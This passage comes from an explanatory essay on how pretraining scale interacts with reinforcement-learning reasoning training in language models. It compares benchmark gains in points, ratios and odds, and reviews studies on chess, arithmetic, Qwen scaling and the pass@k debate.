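|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2.7 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.1 | 75.7 | 22.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
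| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 79.2 | 69.9 | 8.5 | 37 |

In percentage points, the gain on GPQA is four times the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. As a ratio of scores, it is less than half as large, and in odds the two gains are nearly the same.

The same ambiguity affects the empty cell. Suppose OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the training that turned GPT-4o into o1, and that there was no interaction. The score one should expect depends on which kind of gain stays constant:

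| Test | GPT-4.5 (%) | Same gain in points (%) | Same ratio of scores (%) | Same ratio of odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.5 | 92.1 | 99.1 | 86.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 106.6 | 312.5 | 95.6 |

If the new model scored 13% on Humanity's Last Exam, the interaction would be positive when measured in points and negative when measured as ratios or odds. On AIME, two of the predictions exceed 100%, so the test's maximum score guarantees a negative interaction in points.

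Measuring the gain in odds avoids the impossible predictions and fits the compute conversion. On a sigmoid curve, a constant odds ratio means that reasoning training is worth the same multiple of pretraining compute at every scale. To say that reasoning training is "worth ten times the compute" without naming a scale is to assume that the odds ratio is constant. Testing that assumption requires experiments that vary both pretraining compute and reasoning training.

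### Experiments that vary both factors

Nobody outside a large company can afford to train a GPT-4o-sized model several times, so researchers have used small models and simple tasks. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models on records of human games, written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning traces, which list possible continuations as sequences of moves, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The main experiment covered 36 pretraining runs followed by reinforcement learning, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters.

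For each run, Shen and colleagues fitted a line to the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt:

R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_ref is the score when C equals a fixed reference amount C_ref, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. Both R_ref and B depended on pretraining. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning also scored higher after it, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as C_ref increased from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations. B increased with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Model size had a weaker effect.

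In the formula fitted by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning adds more points when the base model has had more pretraining. When they refitted it with one model size left out at a time, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining tokens.

Part of this interaction may be due to the unit of measurement. Shen and colleagues treat their line as a short stretch of an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, so a model that has climbed further from the bottom toward the middle will show a larger B. For this reason, they measured B on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models approached the maximum score and their slopes shrank. The steeper gains from longer pretraining are therefore a local result, as Shen and colleagues say.

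To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics-heavy text and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Each checkpoint then received the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on about 24,900 problems. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and steeper gains on 500 held-out problems. This experiment varied only the amount of pretraining text, using one model size and one pretraining run.

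Applying results from these models to GPT-4o requires a very large extrapolation. When Shen and colleagues predicted results for their held-out 680-million-parameter models, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the smaller sizes. Epoch AI has also found that some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, so a small experiment can miss an effect entirely. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that the method began to work when DeepSeek moved to models with 230 billion and 671 billion.

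Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came closer to full size. They applied one reinforcement-learning recipe to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and tracked the share of mathematics problems that each model failed. The failure rate L fell with compute C according to

log L = −k × log C + E, with k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

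N is the number of parameters, and N₀, K_max and E are fitted values. With a higher k, each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger fraction of the remaining failures. For models much smaller than N₀, k grows almost in proportion to size, and for much larger ones it approaches K_max. In the experiments, the improvement levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. At the same compute, the 32-billion model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one, because a smaller model gets more training steps. Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same formula.

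Here the interaction is positive but weakens with size, and the gain is measured in a different unit, the fraction of failures removed. The gains were mostly limited to mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

In a third experiment the interaction was negative. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and made two further versions of it. One received more ordinary pretraining. The other received a new kind of pretraining that rewards the model for thoughts that help it predict the next token. All three versions then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

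| Base | Before later training (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 39.3 | 9.0 |
| More ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 | 9.1 |
| Pretraining with rewarded thoughts | 36.0 | 42.5 | 6.5 |

These are averages over mathematics and science tests. The base already trained to think gained least, much as DeepSeek-V3's head start reduced R1's measured gain. The middle row combines a smaller gain on mathematics with a larger one on science. On mathematics, additional ordinary pretraining raised the base's score from 24.4% to 30.8%, but after identical later training the two versions scored almost the same, 34.3% and 34.6%. On science, the extra pretraining slightly lowered the base's score. The extra pretraining used only 1 billion tokens, too little to represent a real increase in scale.

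### Headroom and the edge of competence

A study with synthetic tasks suggests why the sign can vary. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems with a controlled number of operations. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

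Zhang and colleagues reported pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On problems of the kind seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but never pass@128. On longer problems, with 11 to 20 operations, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, and did so consistently when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Those problems were just beyond what the model had learned, but close enough that it still solved some of them in many attempts. Zhang and colleagues call this region the edge of competence.

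The study also varied how much of the pretraining text put the same arithmetic in a different story. Reinforcement learning could carry the skill over to the new setting when this share was 1%, even on the hardest problems, but not when it was zero or 0.1%.

Together, the two experiments predict that the gain from reinforcement learning first grows and then shrinks as pretraining improves. When the base lacks the basic skills for a task, more pretraining gives reinforcement learning something to work on. Once pretraining covers the task well, little remains to add. GPT-4o solved about one AIME problem in eleven, so AIME seems to have been at the edge of its ability, and o1's gain there was very large. On FrontierMath, where both GPT-4o and o1-preview solved under 2%, most problems were probably too far beyond the base model's ability for the first round of reasoning training to help. This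 is only a guess by analogy, since Zhang and colleagues varied the content of the pretraining text, not the size of the model.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

A dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a base model underlies the experiments. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the sceptical case. It compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During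 one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Both can happen at once, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts. It scores 5% with one attempt and nearly 100% with 256 (pass@256). After training, it solves 40 of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 60. Its single-attempt score rises to 36%, but its pass@256 falls to 40%.

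A base model given 256 attempts may reach the right answer by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base solved 25 such problems and had a valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the trained models were drawing on solutions the base could already produce. By contrast, a small model trained on the output of R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts.

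The best-known opposing work is ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found large improvements on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models do badly on. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites seven papers for each side. Zhang and colleagues think the two sides tested different things. Standard mathematics and programming tests use material that pretraining had already covered, whereas the synthetic tasks left room for improvement.

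Later work mostly supports a mixed answer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, the single-attempt score usually rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base rarely solved, the single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

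Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 responses per question from each model. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base, but 12.7% of its responses followed a strategy that the base had not used in its 16 responses to that question. This is weak evidence of new ability, because a strategy that the base uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

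The same difficulty affects *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). It tracked problems that the base had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, while others that had been solvable stopped being so. But a base that solves a problem on 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing all 256, and without any training it would more likely than not solve the problem at least once in another 256. Some of the new successes would therefore appear without training.

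Some evidence for the sharpening view, that training only makes a model more likely to use its best existing solutions, is ambiguous. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, defend this view with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised the model's first-attempt score from 58.0% to 61.3% and its score with 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the 94.5% score before training as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But training also reduced the number of problems left unsolved after 256 attempts by about 44%, while it reduced first-attempt failures by only about 8%.

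*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models, while its own method raised it by 9.8 points over the base. In each of three rounds, the method found the problems at the limit of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and the teacher's solutions were meant to overcome this. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning can overcome it alone.

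The chess models show both effects directly, because the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. This may be why reinforcement learning hardly improved the larger chess models' scores with 16 attempts, while more pretraining did.

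The two views explain the gain in a same-base pair differently. If reinforcement learning only draws ability out, the gap between V3-Base and R1-Zero measures how much usable ability DeepSeek's pretraining had left untapped. The scale of pretraining would have produced that ability, and further gains at the same scale would stop somewhere near the base's score with many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that this limit was still more than 40 points above the trained models' single-attempt score, so there could be a lot of room for further gains. If reinforcement learning also adds ability, the limit can rise without a larger base.

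R1 does not settle the matter. It learned mainly by imitation, which Yue and colleagues found widens what a model can solve, but its teachers had been trained from the same V3-Base by reinforcement learning. A direct test would sample V3-Base several hundred times on each question that R1-Zero solves. Outsiders could run this test on Humanity's Last Exam but not on FrontierMath.

### Reinforcement learning has its own scale

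So far, M has been either 0 or 1. In practice a developer also chooses how much compute to spend on reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the results for a given model and set of training problems with an S-shaped curve. As Shen and colleagues write it, the curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^γ)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has covered half the distance from R₀ to A, and γ sets the steepness. The base model and choices such as the batch size can shift the ceiling. Shen and colleagues could estimate A only for their 20-million-parameter chess models, which needed little enough compute to train until the curve flattened. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained models.

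A pair of models that share a base therefore measures the gain at one base size and one amount of reinforcement learning, and that amount has grown fast. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training grew tenfold from o1 to o3. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.0% to about 20% between the two models, but o3 probably has a newer base, which may account for part of the rise.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the model had received ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as the reasoning version of Grok 3. Its chart showed the same amount of pretraining compute for both models, and Grok 4's reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as its pretraining. If the chart is accurate, this comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement-learning compute better than comparing o1 and o3 does. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without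 tools. Measuring the gain from the tenfold increase would also require a score for Grok 3's reasoning version under the same conditions.

Growth at this rate takes little compute only at the start. Ten times DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 would take about 55% as many GPU hours as pretraining, and a hundred times as much would take 5.5 times as many. If each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, as in the middle of the chess curves, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

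In the chess experiments with a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. The best share from the fitted formula is about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Reinforcement learning on a weakly pretrained model was a poor use of compute at any budget. These percentages are specific to chess and are not recommendations for language models.

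Epoch AI gives a similar explanation for why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In 2025, post-training still used little compute compared with pretraining and gave better returns, so OpenAI could improve its product faster by expanding post-training on a smaller base than by doing the same on a base the size of GPT-4.5. OpenAI reported a score of 24.8% for GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, against GPT-4.5's 5.4%. Epoch AI expected the drop in total compute to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the whole training budget several times over, and a larger base becomes worthwhile again.
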